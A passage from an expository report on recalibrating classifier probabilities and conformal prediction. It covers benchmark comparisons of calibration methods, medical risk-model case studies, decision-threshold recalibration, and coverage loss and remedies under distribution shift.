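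Theory partly explains the good results. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that the guarantee for jackknife+ rises to nearly 1 − α if the training method is stable, meaning that removing one training case rarely changes predictions for new cases. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) proves that cross-conformal coverage approaches the target in large samples under two mild assumptions. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) shows that cross-conformal sets become equivalent to full conformal sets when the scores are stable and each case has its own fold.

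These results are not very informative for 2,000 cases. For a model that averages the five nearest neighbours, Barber and colleagues' stability bound allows coverage to fall short by up to 4√(5/n). With 2,000 cases, that is 20 percentage points, compared with 10 under the assumption-free guarantee. Reducing it to one point would take 800,000 cases.

Another approach replaces p-values with e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 when the label is true. An average of e-values is still an e-value, so combining folds doesn't weaken the guarantee, as *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (2026) explains. At α = 0.1, the method rules out a label when its e-value reaches 10, which happens to a true label at most 10% of the time. The actual rate is often well below that limit, so the sets can be larger than necessary.

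### Using a validation set again

Many analysts already have a validation set, which they used to tune settings or to stop training before the model overfitted. Using it again for calibration saves data, but the model was chosen partly because it happened to do well on those cases. Its scores there are therefore slightly too good, and the exact coverage guarantee no longer holds.

The loss of coverage is limited if the candidate models don't depend on the validation labels. For one model fixed in advance, the older bound in the previous section limits the probability that coverage falls far below the target. Choosing among M candidates multiplies that limit by M. The table gives the resulting 95% confidence lower limits on coverage for 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target.

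| Candidates compared on the 1,000 cases | Coverage is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.1% |
| 20 settings | 84.5% |
| 100 stopping points | 83.8% |

Comparing 100 stopping points therefore lowers the limit by only 2.3 points, even if the worst one is chosen. The calculation doesn't cover a search in which validation results determine which settings to try next, or a learning rate that changes when the validation loss stops improving.

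Exact guarantees are possible with more work. Zhou and colleagues credit Yang and Kuchibhotla with the first selection procedures that provably maintain marginal coverage. They also cite methods by Liang and colleagues that use full conformal prediction to correct for the selection without another data split.

Reusing data to calibrate probabilities is least risky when the correction has only one or two parameters, because it can't fit much of the noise. Vovk and colleagues tuned their classifiers on the same cases they used for calibration, and the resulting probabilities still did well on separate test data. However, the Venn-Abers guarantee doesn't strictly cover classifiers tuned this way.

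Reusing the validation set for calibration is not safe if the final model has trained on it, because the problem of memorised labels returns. This is easy to overlook, since many tuning programs automatically retrain on all the data they received once they find the best settings.

### When a split costs little

With a large dataset, there is little reason to avoid a split. If the hospital had 100,000 cases and the same learning curve, holding out 1,000 would raise the Brier score by about one millionth. With a random forest, the analyst can avoid a split at any dataset size by scoring each training case with only the trees that didn't train on it. This gives out-of-sample scores without retraining.

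A pretrained model also loses little performance when data is held out, because it learned mostly from other data. If the hospital buys a finished model and doesn't adjust it, all 2,000 cases can go to calibration, provided that the developer didn't train on them. If the hospital fine-tunes the model, the performance lost by holding out cases depends on the learning curve for fine-tuning.

The hospital could also train on all 2,000 cases and calibrate later, on patients seen after deployment. The model has never trained on these patients, and they may resemble future patients more closely than the old records do. But the hospital has to wait for their outcomes, and until then the model's probabilities are uncorrected. It also needs outcomes for a representative group. If doctors order the confirming test only for patients with high scores, the hospital will learn little about how often the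 complication occurs at low scores.

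## Does recalibration improve predicted risks in practice?

Holding out cases for calibration is worthwhile only if recalibration improves predictions for new cases, which depends mostly on how wrong the raw probabilities were. In large tests from 2026, recalibration greatly improved the probabilities of image classifiers but did little for well-tuned models of tabular data (one row per case, one column per feature).

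### Nineteen corrections compared

CalArena, the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, contains 1,791 experiments, each pairing a trained classifier with a dataset. In 1,159 of them there are two classes. These cover three kinds of model:

- Classical tabular models, such as logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, on 104 datasets.
- Advanced tabular models on 30 datasets. Most are foundation models, which learn from many other tables before they see the new one.
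- Vision models, in 13 experiments on three image collections.

For the tabular models, Berta and colleagues fitted the corrections to the same validation set they had used to choose each model's settings, so the corrections took no cases away from training.

The main measure is the win rate, the average share of competing methods that a method beats on Brier score. The uncorrected model is counted as one of the methods. Among classical tabular models, its win rate was about 0.5, and the best correction reached only about 0.6. Among advanced tabular models, three corrections exceeded 0.7, while the uncorrected model was below 0.5. Among vision models, the uncorrected model's win rate was below 0.2.

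A win rate counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one, so the next table gives the average reduction in Brier score for nine of the 19 corrections. Two of them have not been described yet. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt scaling on log-odds, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve with a penalty for bending.

| Correction | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
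| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.0321 |
| Spline calibration | 0.0035 | 0.0022 | 0.0285 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.0317 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.0339 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0.0030 | 0.0021 | 0.0260 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.0028 | 0.0016 | 0.0348 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | 0.0302 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0108 |
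| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.0044 | −0.0030 | 0.0260 |

The gains for vision models are about ten times those for tabular models. Even the largest tabular gain, 0.0036, has a margin of error of 0.0039, so the true average could be zero. The tabular gains are also about as small as the loss from estimating a correction, which is up to 0.0025 for ten bins and 1,000 cases.

Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth corrections work better than those that sort cases into bins or blocks. Centred isotonic regression is a good test of this because it removes most of the flat steps in ordinary isotonic regression. It did better than the ordinary version on both kinds of tabular model. On vision models the ordinary version had the better average (0.0302, against 0.0260 for the centred version), but 13 experiments are too few to establish such a small difference.

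Isotonic regression also assumes that risk never falls as the score rises, which seems to be an advantage. Berta and colleagues also tried boosted trees as corrections, and these mostly did worse than methods designed for calibration. When they forced the output of one kind of boosted tree to rise with the score, its results on classical tabular models improved. Making the trees shallower also helped.

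### Why Venn-Abers came first in another benchmark

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested five corrections on 21 classifiers and the 30 two-class datasets that CalArena uses for advanced tabular models. They report the average percentage change from the uncorrected classifier, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Correction | Average change in log loss | Log loss improved in | Average change in Brier score | Brier score improved in |
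|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% of runs | −4.1% | 54.2% of runs |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% of runs | −3.9% | 57.5% of runs |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% of runs | Smaller improvement | – |
| Isotonic regression | Slight rise | – | −3.7% | 52.5% of runs |

The fifth correction, a recent method called Pearsonify, made both measures worse.

Venn-Abers came first here on both averages, but in CalArena it barely improved on the uncorrected tabular models by win rate. One reason is that the classifiers differed. Berta and colleagues tuned their tabular models, while Manokhin and Grønhaug used default settings and the same minimal data preparation for every classifier. Three of their classifiers, a simple neural network, naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, tended to have a worse log loss than a model that predicts the overall event rate for everyone. A nearest-neighbour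 classifier, for example, can give the true class a probability of 0 if none of the neighbours belongs to it. Almost any correction that moves such predictions away from 0 will greatly improve the log loss.

Averaging percentage changes gives these rescues a lot of weight. If recalibration lowers one classifier's log loss by 75% and raises that of four others by 1% each, the average change is −14%, even though four of the five classifiers got worse. Platt scaling, for example, improved log loss in only about half of the runs, yet the average improvement was nearly 10%.

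The two benchmarks agree much better when compared on the same measure. In CalArena's results for classical tabular models, the average reduction in log loss was 0.0162 for Venn-Abers, 0.0122 for beta calibration and 0.0102 for Platt scaling on probabilities, while isotonic regression increased log loss. Manokhin and Grønhaug found the same order. Venn-Abers looks worse in CalArena's main ranking because that ranking uses the Brier score, counts wins instead of averaging gains, and includes strong competitors such as quadratic scaling and splines.

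How well Platt scaling works also depends on the input to its logistic curve. The formula in Manokhin and Grønhaug's paper applies the curve to the classifier's score rather than its log-odds. In CalArena, fitting the curve to log-odds worked much better than fitting it to probabilities, so Manokhin and Grønhaug's result may understate what Platt scaling can do.

Another difference is where the calibration cases come from. Manokhin and Grønhaug took them from the training data, so each corrected classifier learned from fewer cases than the uncorrected one. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the correction from that of the smaller training set. All five corrections had this disadvantage, so it doesn't explain why Venn-Abers came first. It could explain some of the cases in which a good classifier got worse under every correction.

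### Better Brier score, worse log loss

Isotonic regression lowered the average Brier score in both benchmarks but raised the average log loss. A few predictions of exactly 0 or 1 can cause this disagreement.

Suppose none of the 200 lowest-scoring patients in a calibration set has a complication. Isotonic regression then predicts a risk of 0% for new patients with scores in that range, while the uncorrected model predicts 3%. Of the next 200 of these patients, one has the complication, a rate of 0.5%.

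| Prediction for all 200 patients | Distance from the observed rate | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 3% | 2.5 points | 0.0056 | 0.048 |
| Isotonic regression, 0 | 0.5 points | 0.0050 | Infinite |
| Isotonic regression, 0 replaced by 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.5 points | 0.0050 | 0.173 |
| Isotonic regression, 0 replaced by 0.001 | 0.4 points | 0.0050 | 0.036 |
| Venn-Abers, 1/202 | Almost none | 0.0050 | 0.031 |

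Isotonic regression moves the prediction closer to the observed rate and lowers the Brier score, but the one patient with a complication makes the log loss infinite unless the software clips the prediction. Isotonic regression appears to more than triple the log loss with a clipping limit of 10⁻¹⁵, but to reduce it by a quarter with a limit of 0.001. Published log losses for isotonic regression are therefore hard to compare unless each paper reports its limit.

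Venn-Abers uses nearly the same fit as isotonic regression but never outputs 0 or 1, which gave it a much lower log loss in CalArena. On classical tabular models, the two methods reduced the Brier score by similar amounts, 0.0023 for isotonic regression and 0.0028 for Venn-Abers. But isotonic regression raised the average log loss by 0.162, the worst result of all 19 corrections, while Venn-Abers lowered it by 0.016. The rise has a margin of error of 0.167, which suggests it comes largely from a minority of datasets. On vision models, isotonic regression raised log loss by 0.23 and Venn-Abers lowered it by 1.15.

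Expected calibration error (ECE) can also make a harmful correction look good. On classical tabular models, histogram binning with equal-count bins reduced ECE the most, by 0.024, but had the worst Brier score. It made the models worse at separating cases, which ECE doesn't measure. Manokhin and Grønhaug found a clearer example with a related measure, on which the best of their 21 classifiers predicted the overall event rate for everyone.

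### Medical risk models before and after

Studies of individual medical models show which errors remain after recalibration. The first four models in this table are from 2026 and use isotonic regression. The fifth, from 2024, uses logistic recalibration, which is the same as Platt scaling on log-odds.

| Outcome | Brier score | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within five years | 0.097 → 0.055 | −1.81 → −0.73 | 0.90 → 0.48 |
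| Leg or foot pain in children | 0.057 → 0.049 | −0.98 → 0.40 | 0.75 → 0.80 |
| Fatty liver in lean adults | 0.286 → 0.109 | 0.10 afterwards | 0.68 afterwards |
| Overweight or obesity in adolescents | 0.213 → 0.196 | – | – |
| Malnutrition in hospital | See below | −1.17 → −0.07 | 1.37 → 0.88 |

Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score of all four models. But the reported calibration slopes stayed below 1, so the corrected risks were still too extreme.

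Lin, Lin and Chuang (2026), in *Toward practical screening of mortality risk*, predicted deaths among 9,957 American adults aged 40 or over from five features, including age and two blood markers of heart damage or strain. Recalibration reduced the Brier score by more than 40%, but the calibration slope fell from near its ideal value of 1 to 0.48. They describe the lower slope as an expected compression of the risks, but a slope of 0.48 means that the risks are spread too widely. The calibration set had about 1,045 people, an estimated 136 of whom died, and they had already used it to decide when to stop training. With so few deaths, isotonic regression can easily give the lowest-scoring people a risk at or near 0. These extreme values strongly affect the slope because it is measured on log-odds.

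The remaining intercept of −0.73 probably has a different cause. In the sample, 13% of people died. But the survey deliberately oversamples some groups, and after weighting to represent the whole population, the death rate is only 6.3%, a difference of −0.80 in log-odds. Lin and colleagues used the survey weights when they measured calibration. If they fitted isotonic regression without them, as seems likely, the corrected risks would match the sample's death rate and be too high by about this amount.

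Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A TyG–UHR-based machine learning model for screening lean MAFLD*, trained a model to detect fatty liver disease in people of normal weight at a Chinese hospital, then applied it to 2,216 Americans. They used half of the Americans to fit the isotonic regression and the other half to test it. The raw probabilities left a lot of room for improvement. Their Brier score was 0.286, while predicting the overall rate of 15.6% for everyone would have scored 0.131. Recalibration lowered the score to 0.109. It also reduced log loss from 1.253 to 0.388, so isotonic regression doesn't always make log loss worse.

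The correction also created ties between patients, which lowered the model's AUC from 0.826 to 0.810. The uncorrected scores would be slightly better for a programme that simply invites the highest-risk people for a scan.

Ji and colleagues chose isotonic regression because it had a lower Brier score on the calibration half, 0.094. Its score on the other half was 0.109. If they scored the methods on the same cases they fitted them to, no increasing curve could have scored better than isotonic regression, which minimises the squared error on those cases. A fair comparison would have needed separate cases or cross-validation.

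### The malnutrition model

In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) studied a random forest that hospitals in New York already used to decide which patients a dietitian should see. They fitted two corrections, one to the intercept alone and one to both the intercept and the slope, using data from nearly 50,000 patients admitted in 2021 and 2022. They then tested both corrections on 17,278 patients admitted in 2023.

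| Correction | Average gap between predicted and observed risk | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 points | 26 points |
| Intercept only | 4 points | 22 points |
| Intercept and slope | 1 point | 3 points |

Changing the intercept closed most of the average gap, because the model's main error was overestimating risk. But the largest gap hardly changed until the correction included the slope. Of the five medical models, recalibration worked best for this one, partly because the calibration set was very large and a two-parameter curve could fit the error.

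The paper also reports that the Brier score fell from 0.26 to 0.21 with either correction. If the reported gaps are right, 0.21 can't be an ordinary Brier score. With 23% of patients malnourished, predicting 23% for everyone scores 0.18, and a model whose risks are never off by more than three points can't do noticeably worse than that. The paper elsewhere labels the measure "rescaled", which may explain the discrepancy, but the gaps are safer evidence than the Brier scores.

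Recalibration improved the model's calibration but reduced its sensitivity, the share of malnourished patients it flagged, from 75% to 35% overall and to 27% among women. The ranking of patients did not change, but their predicted risks fell, so far fewer patients exceeded the cut-off. Based on the reported error rates, the model would have flagged about 38% of all patients before recalibration and 14% after it. A hospital that recalibrates its model without reviewing the cut-off could therefore miss many patients it used to find. Liou and colleagues expect that a lower cut-off would raise the sensitivity again.

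Hoang Thanh, Nguyen Thi and Nguyen Khac (2026), in *Broader factors associated with current adolescent overweight/obesity status in YRBSS 2023*, avoided this problem by converting the cut-offs along with the probabilities. Isotonic regression changed their original cut-off from 0.564 to 0.439 and a more sensitive one from 0.428 to 0.304.

### How much an intercept shift would achieve

Several of these models overestimated risk because their developers had given cases of a rare outcome extra weight in training. If each positive case counted w times, subtracting ln w from the predicted log-odds roughly corrects the overestimate. An analyst who knows w can do this without any calibration cases, but the result still needs checking because flexible models don't follow the formula exactly.

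Hoang Thanh and colleagues trained a random forest on data to which they had added artificial positive cases, then corrected it with isotonic regression. We can roughly estimate from their results that subtracting a constant from every prediction would have achieved about 80% of the improvement in Brier score. ECE was 0.116 before the correction. If the added cases pushed all the predictions in the same direction, the average prediction was too high by 0.116. Subtracting a constant error lowers the Brier score by the square of that error, here 0.0135, and isotonic regression lowered it by 0.0166.

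For the mortality model, a shift might have been better than isotonic regression. The slope before correction was 0.90, close to the target, and a shift doesn't change the slope. With enough data to set the shift accurately, the intercept would have been near 0 and the slope 0.90, compared with −0.73 and 0.48 after isotonic regression. Lin and colleagues don't report how heavily they weighted deaths. Giving the two outcomes equal total weight would shift the log-odds by ln(87/13), or 1.90, which is close to the observed error of 1.81, but about 0.8 of that error may come from the survey weights.

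*Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* reports two models with the same class weighting. The logistic regression had a calibration intercept of −1.28 and a slope of 0.94, and according to the paper it would need only a new intercept. The tree-based model had a slope of 0.75, so changing only the intercept would have left its predicted risks too extreme. Isotonic regression raised that slope only to 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.93) and turned an overestimate of risk into an underestimate. The two models ranked children equally well, with almost identical AUCs, but the logistic regression was easier to correct.

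None of these three isotonic studies reports an intercept-only correction, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement required isotonic regression. Liou and colleagues' comparison shows how informative that result can be.

### Calibrating near a treatment threshold

If doctors use a predicted risk only to decide whether to treat, errors far from the treatment threshold do no harm. With a 10% threshold, a patient whose true risk is 40% is treated whether the model predicts 30% or 50%. A standard correction fits a two-parameter curve to all the patients without giving extra weight to those near the threshold, so it may fit badly there if most patients' risks are far from it.

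Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, measure the value of a model's decisions by standardised net benefit. For a threshold R and an event rate π,

net benefit = sensitivity − (R / (1 − R)) × ((1 − π) / π) × false-positive rate.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom the model selects for treatment, and the false-positive rate is the share of people without the event whom it selects. The maximum is 1. The factor R / (1 − R), where R is the risk threshold for treatment, is the harm of an unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of a necessary one. American guidelines from 2013 recommended statins for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 7.5%. This threshold implies that the benefit of treating one person who would have had an event equals the harm of about 12 unnecessary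 treatments.

Mishra and colleagues prove that, when higher scores mean higher risk, a risk score reaches the highest net benefit possible through recalibration if and only if it is calibrated at R. They also offer a quick way to check whether a better correction is worth looking for. Recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it affects treatment only by changing where in that order treatment begins. The analyst can therefore try every cut-off on the original scores, holding the harms and benefits fixed, and find the highest net benefit. If a standard correction already comes close to it, a special method can add little.

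When it doesn't, they propose two variants of logistic recalibration. The weighted version gives more weight to patients whose observed event rates are near the threshold. The constrained version chooses the curve that best fits all the patients from among those whose net benefit is within one standard error of the estimated maximum.

They tested both on simulated patients with a threshold of 30%. These are the net benefits for two of their four kinds of error.

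| Error in the original risks | Calibration cases | No correction | Standard | Weighted | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low near the threshold, too high elsewhere | 500 | 0.430 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.458 |
| Too low near the threshold, too high elsewhere | 5,000 | 0.430 | 0.455 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| Too high everywhere | 500 | 0.282 | 0.417 | 0.418 | 0.417 |
| Too high everywhere | 5,000 | 0.282 | 0.413 | 0.421 | 0.435 |

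When the predicted risks are too high everywhere, the standard correction achieves most of the possible gain. The special methods matter more when the error changes direction near the threshold, and mostly when there are thousands of cases. With 500 cases, too few patients are near the threshold to justify ignoring the others, and the weighted method gives results close to those of the standard one.

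A study of 4,830 Americans without cardiovascular disease gave a similar result. For the whole group, standard recalibration of the guideline's risk score came close to the maximum. The exception was a group of 538 Black men, for whom the score predicted an average risk of 12.5% when only 7.1% had an event. For them, standard recalibration barely changed the net benefit, from 0.175 to 0.165, because it reduced unnecessary treatment but also missed many more men who later had an event. The net benefit was 0.211 with the constrained method and 0.295 with the weighted method.

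These figures come from only about 38 events, and the 95% confidence interval for the weighted method runs from 0.01 to 0.58. Mishra and colleagues say they can't draw firm conclusions from these figures. The example does show that a correction can make the average predicted risk match the observed event rate without improving treatment decisions.

Isotonic regression doesn't need a separate version for each threshold, but it estimates the risk near a threshold mainly from patients whose predicted risks are close to it, so it has the same shortage of cases as the weighted method.

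### Many classes and language models

With more than two classes, the best correction in CalArena was structured matrix scaling. It lets each class's corrected probability depend on the original probabilities of all the classes, and uses penalties to keep its many parameters small. Its win rate was close to 0.7 on classical tabular models and 0.95 on vision models. Plain matrix scaling has as many parameters but weaker protection against overfitting, and it did little better than temperature scaling, which has only one parameter.

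Correcting each class separately works less well as the number of classes grows. The best such method, spline calibration, beat structured matrix scaling on datasets with three classes but did worse when the comparison also included datasets with more classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Berta and colleagues tested isotonic regression, centred isotonic regression, two kinds of histogram binning and Platt scaling on log-odds, each fitted class by class. All except Platt scaling made the original probabilities worse, and Platt scaling did worse than temperature scaling. The best method was a weighted average of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and an equal probability for every class.

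CalArena contains no language models, and Berta and colleagues describe calibrating them as an open problem. Few of these corrections can run when a language model predicts the next word or word fragment, because it chooses among so many possibilities. When it sorts documents into two categories or judges whether an answer is correct, any of the two-class methods could in principle correct its probabilities. But neither benchmark tested this, so their rankings may not apply.

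### When recalibration helped and when it did harm

Recalibration helped most consistently when a model's error was large and simple, as it was for the vision models, the fatty liver model in its new population and the malnutrition model. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, calibration generally improved linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that separates the classes with a straight boundary.

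Recalibration made little difference when a model was already close to calibrated. In CalArena, even the best correction reduced the average Brier score of advanced tabular models by only 0.0003 on problems with more than two classes. In the other benchmark, TabICL, a foundation model, had the best log loss of all 21 classifiers, and its uncorrected version ranked ahead of its corrected ones. The uncorrected versions of CatBoost, a kind of boosted tree, and the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, also ranked ahead of their corrected ones. However, beta calibration improved the ranking of TabPFN, another strong foundation model.

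Recalibration was most likely to worsen predictions when it had to estimate too much from too few cases, as with isotonic regression on 1,000 classes, or when it merged cases that the model had correctly separated, as with histogram binning. Holding out cases for calibration also leaves fewer for training, which can make a strong model worse. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's test, CatBoost's log loss generally rose after calibration. An analyst who sees the same rise on separate test cases should keep the original probabilities and return the calibration cases to the training set.

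## What happens when new cases differ from the calibration data?

An isotonic correction or a conformal threshold is fitted to the calibration cases. It carries over to new cases only if they are exchangeable with the old ones, and this can fail when a hospital buys new equipment, admits different patients or changes its treatments. The calibration set can't be used to detect these changes on its own, because it contains only old cases.

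### Changes in the inputs, the base rate and the outcome

A change in the inputs changes the mix of cases, but cases with the same features keep the same risk. The hospital's prediction sets contain the true label for 98% of patients under 70 and 58% of older patients, so overall coverage is 90% when a fifth of the patients are older. At a second hospital, where half the patients are older, the same threshold gives 78% coverage.

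An isotonic map can fail in the same way. Suppose that among patients with a score of 0.3, 20% of the younger ones and 40% of the older ones have a complication. If 80% of the patients with this score in the calibration data are younger, the map predicts 24%, but the true rate is 30% in a new group where only half are younger.

If patients with the same score had the same risk at any age, the isotonic map would stay correct, but the conformal threshold could still give too little coverage. In an earlier example, a classifier's probabilities were exactly right, and its prediction sets covered every easy case but only 82% of the hard ones. A clinic that sees only hard cases would get 82% coverage instead of 91%.

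A change in the base rate alters how common the event is, while patients with the event look the same as before, and so do patients without it. In the example with 200 patients, isotonic regression corrected predictions of 20% and 60% to 35% and 45%. Suppose a second hospital has a complication rate of 10% instead of 40%. These are the expected numbers among 800 of its patients:

| | Original prediction 20% | Original prediction 60% | All patients |
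|---|---|---|---|
| With a complication | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Without a complication | 390 | 330 | 720 |
| Observed rate | 8.2% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Prediction after isotonic regression | 35% | 45% | 39.7% |

The map predicts about 318 complications, and 80 occur.

The conformal sets do better here, partly because the complication rate happened to fall. With an 80% target, patients in the lower group get "no complication" alone and the others get both labels. The sets miss only the 35 complications in the lower group, so coverage rises from 82.5% to 95.6%. If the complication rate had risen to 70% instead, coverage would have fallen to 69%. A separate threshold for each class prevents this shortfall. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that coverage within every class implies coverage at any base rate.

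The relation between inputs and outcome can also change. Suppose a resistant infection spreads through the first hospital, and 60% of the patients in the lower group now have a complication, up from 35%. Their features and scores look the same as before, so this kind of change shows up only in the outcomes. The isotonic map still predicts 35%, and coverage at the 80% target falls from 82.5% to 70%.

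### How much coverage real models have lost

Three medical studies measured coverage on data from a new source. The last column gives the standard deviation that measured coverage would have if true coverage were on target and only the limited number of new cases caused it to vary.

| Study | Target | Coverage, original source | Coverage, new source | New cases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
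| Skin lesions | 90% | 90.4% | 84.2% | 1,376 | 0.8 points |
| Pancreatic cancer, best of four procedures | 95% | – | 85.3% | 150 | 1.8 points |
| Lymphoma | 95% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 789 | 0.8 points |

In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained the skin-lesion classifier to distinguish four diagnoses. They used mostly images from dermatoscopes (magnifying skin cameras) for training and tested it on smartphone photographs from Brazil. The six-point drop in coverage is far too large to be sampling noise in 1,376 photographs, but its exact size is uncertain. The 84.2% is an average over five training runs, whose coverage had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 78% to 91%.

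The class mix also changed, with basal cell carcinoma rising from 5% of the original images to 61% of the photographs. Shakir and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, so this change alone shouldn't have lowered coverage. But it made overall coverage depend mainly on the basal cell carcinoma threshold, which they set using about 60 calibration images at most. Coverage from a threshold based on 60 cases has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, which could explain part of the variation between runs.

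The prediction sets grew from 1.56 to 1.89 labels on average, but not enough to keep coverage at 90%. When a set contained a single label, the classifier's top label was right for 90% of the original images but only 65% of the photographs. Calibration also worsened. After temperature scaling on the original data, the expected calibration error was 3.4% on the original images and 11.6% on the photographs.

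The pancreatic cancer result is harder to interpret. Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, trained a classifier on 140 tumours to distinguish two subtypes and applied it to 150 tumours from another collection. At a 95% target, coverage was 84.7% for split conformal prediction, with or without weighting the calibration cases, 78.0% for CV+ and 85.3% for conformal risk control. The average set held between 0.95 and 1.00 labels, and because nearly every tumour got a single label, coverage mostly measured the classifier's accuracy.

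The small calibration set may explain much of the ten-point shortfall, which is too large to be explained by sampling noise in the 150 new tumours. The set held 21 tumours, nine of them in the smaller class, but a valid 95% threshold for each class needs at least 19 cases per class. With nine cases, the highest possible threshold gives only 90% coverage on average, even if new cases don't differ from the calibration data. Split conformal prediction also had identical coverage at targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. Yasar and colleagues had first corrected the probabilities with isotonic regression fitted to 28 tumours, which probably left few distinct values for the threshold.

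Conformal risk control used one threshold for both classes, and 21 cases are enough to set one. Even without any shift, a calibration set of that size would give coverage of 85.3% or less about 4% of the time. When Yasar and colleagues used 70 calibration tumours from the original collection, coverage rose to 93.3% at the 95% target, but it was 82.0% at the 90% target. With samples this small, 82.0% is a little under two standard deviations below the expected coverage. The collections probably differ in a way that matters, but the evidence is weaker than a ten-point gap suggests.

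A detectable shift doesn't always reduce coverage. Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, used a model to classify lymphomas into three subtypes, then tested it on a second dataset. A statistical test detected a difference between the two datasets' distributions (p = 0.017), yet coverage on the second dataset was above target. About 38% of the prediction sets for the second dataset held two or three labels, compared with 36% for the original test data. With hundreds of samples, a test can detect differences too small to affect coverage.

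### Recalibrating on new labelled cases

Recalibrating on labeled cases from the new setting works for any of the three kinds of change, provided the new setting then stays the same. As with the first calibration, a conformal threshold at a 90% target requires at least nine cases, and stable coverage or a new isotonic map requires about 1,000.

Correcting only the intercept takes fewer labelled patients. If 10% of patients have a complication, 500 labelled patients let us estimate the intercept to within about 0.29, which corresponds to an average risk between 7.7% and 13%.

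Recalibration can't make the classifier separate the classes better. Yasar and colleagues recalibrated on roughly 40 tumours from the new collection (they report conflicting numbers). Coverage at the 95% target rose to 98.4%, but 61% of the tumours got both labels or neither. At an 80% target, coverage was 89% and only 6.5% of the tumours got both labels or neither.

### Adjusting for a known base rate

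If only the base rate has changed, a hospital that knows the new rate can correct its probabilities without any new labelled cases. A registry or billing records might supply the rate. With an old rate of π and a new rate of π′, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

For a change from 40% to 10%, the multiplier is (1/9)/(2/3) = 1/6. A risk of 35% has odds of 0.538. Multiplying these by 1/6 gives odds of 0.090, or a risk of 8.2%. The same multiplier turns 45% into 12.0%. Both results match the observed rates in the table.

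The formula is wrong if the rate fell because the new hospital's patients are younger and the model already uses age. Their scores would already be lower, so the formula would adjust for age twice. The scores can be used as a partial check without labels. If only the base rate had changed, about 53% of the new patients should be in the lower group, so a share of 80% would rule out that explanation.

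Conformal prediction can use the known rate too, by weighting each calibration case by its label's new rate divided by its old rate. Here the weights are 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 for complications and 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 for the rest. This weighting maintains coverage only at the specified rate. Using a separate threshold for each class maintains coverage at every rate, so it doesn't require knowing the new one, but it can produce larger prediction sets.

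### Weighting calibration cases by likelihood ratio

When only the inputs have changed, the analyst can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Each case's weight is the likelihood ratio, which is how common its features are in the new population divided by how common they were in the old one. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, each older patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each younger one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

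Weighted conformal prediction sets the threshold at the lowest score that has at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. The total includes the new case's weight, and the method treats that case's unknown nonconformity score as infinite. Suppose there are 100 calibration patients, 20 of them older, and the new patient is also older. The older calibration patients have a combined weight of 50, the younger ones 50, and the new patient 2.5, for a total of 102.5. At most 10.25 of that can lie above the threshold. The new patient accounts for 2.5, which leaves 7.75, so at most three older calibration patients, at 2.5 each, can have scores above the threshold. Ordinary conformal prediction leaves nine calibration patients above its threshold, and all nine could be older.

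Gupta and colleagues apply the same weights to binned probabilities. The corrected probability for a bin is

Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where the sums run over the calibration cases in the bin. Take a bin of 80 younger patients with 16 complications and 20 older ones with 8. The unweighted rate is 24%. The weighted rate is (16 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5)/100 = 30%, which is correct for the second hospital.

The method needs the features of new cases but not their labels, because the analyst usually has to estimate the ratio. Yasar and colleagues did this by training a second classifier to tell the two tumour collections apart. If it gives a case a probability p of coming from the new collection, the case's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). The coverage guarantee holds when the weights are exactly right, but errors in the estimate can weaken it. For binned probabilities, Gupta and colleagues prove that calibration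 still approaches perfection as the data grow, as long as the estimated ratio converges to the true one.

Uneven weights also reduce the information in the calibration set. By a standard approximation, the 100 weighted patients above carry as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. Weighting can't correct for a kind of patient missing from the calibration set, or for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. In the pancreatic study, weighting made no difference to coverage at the 95% target, perhaps because each class had so few calibration values that new weights could hardly change the threshold.

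### Updating the threshold over time

The remedies so far deal with a single change. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, keeps adjusting as cases arrive. In the version that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes, the threshold moves after every case:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (error − α).

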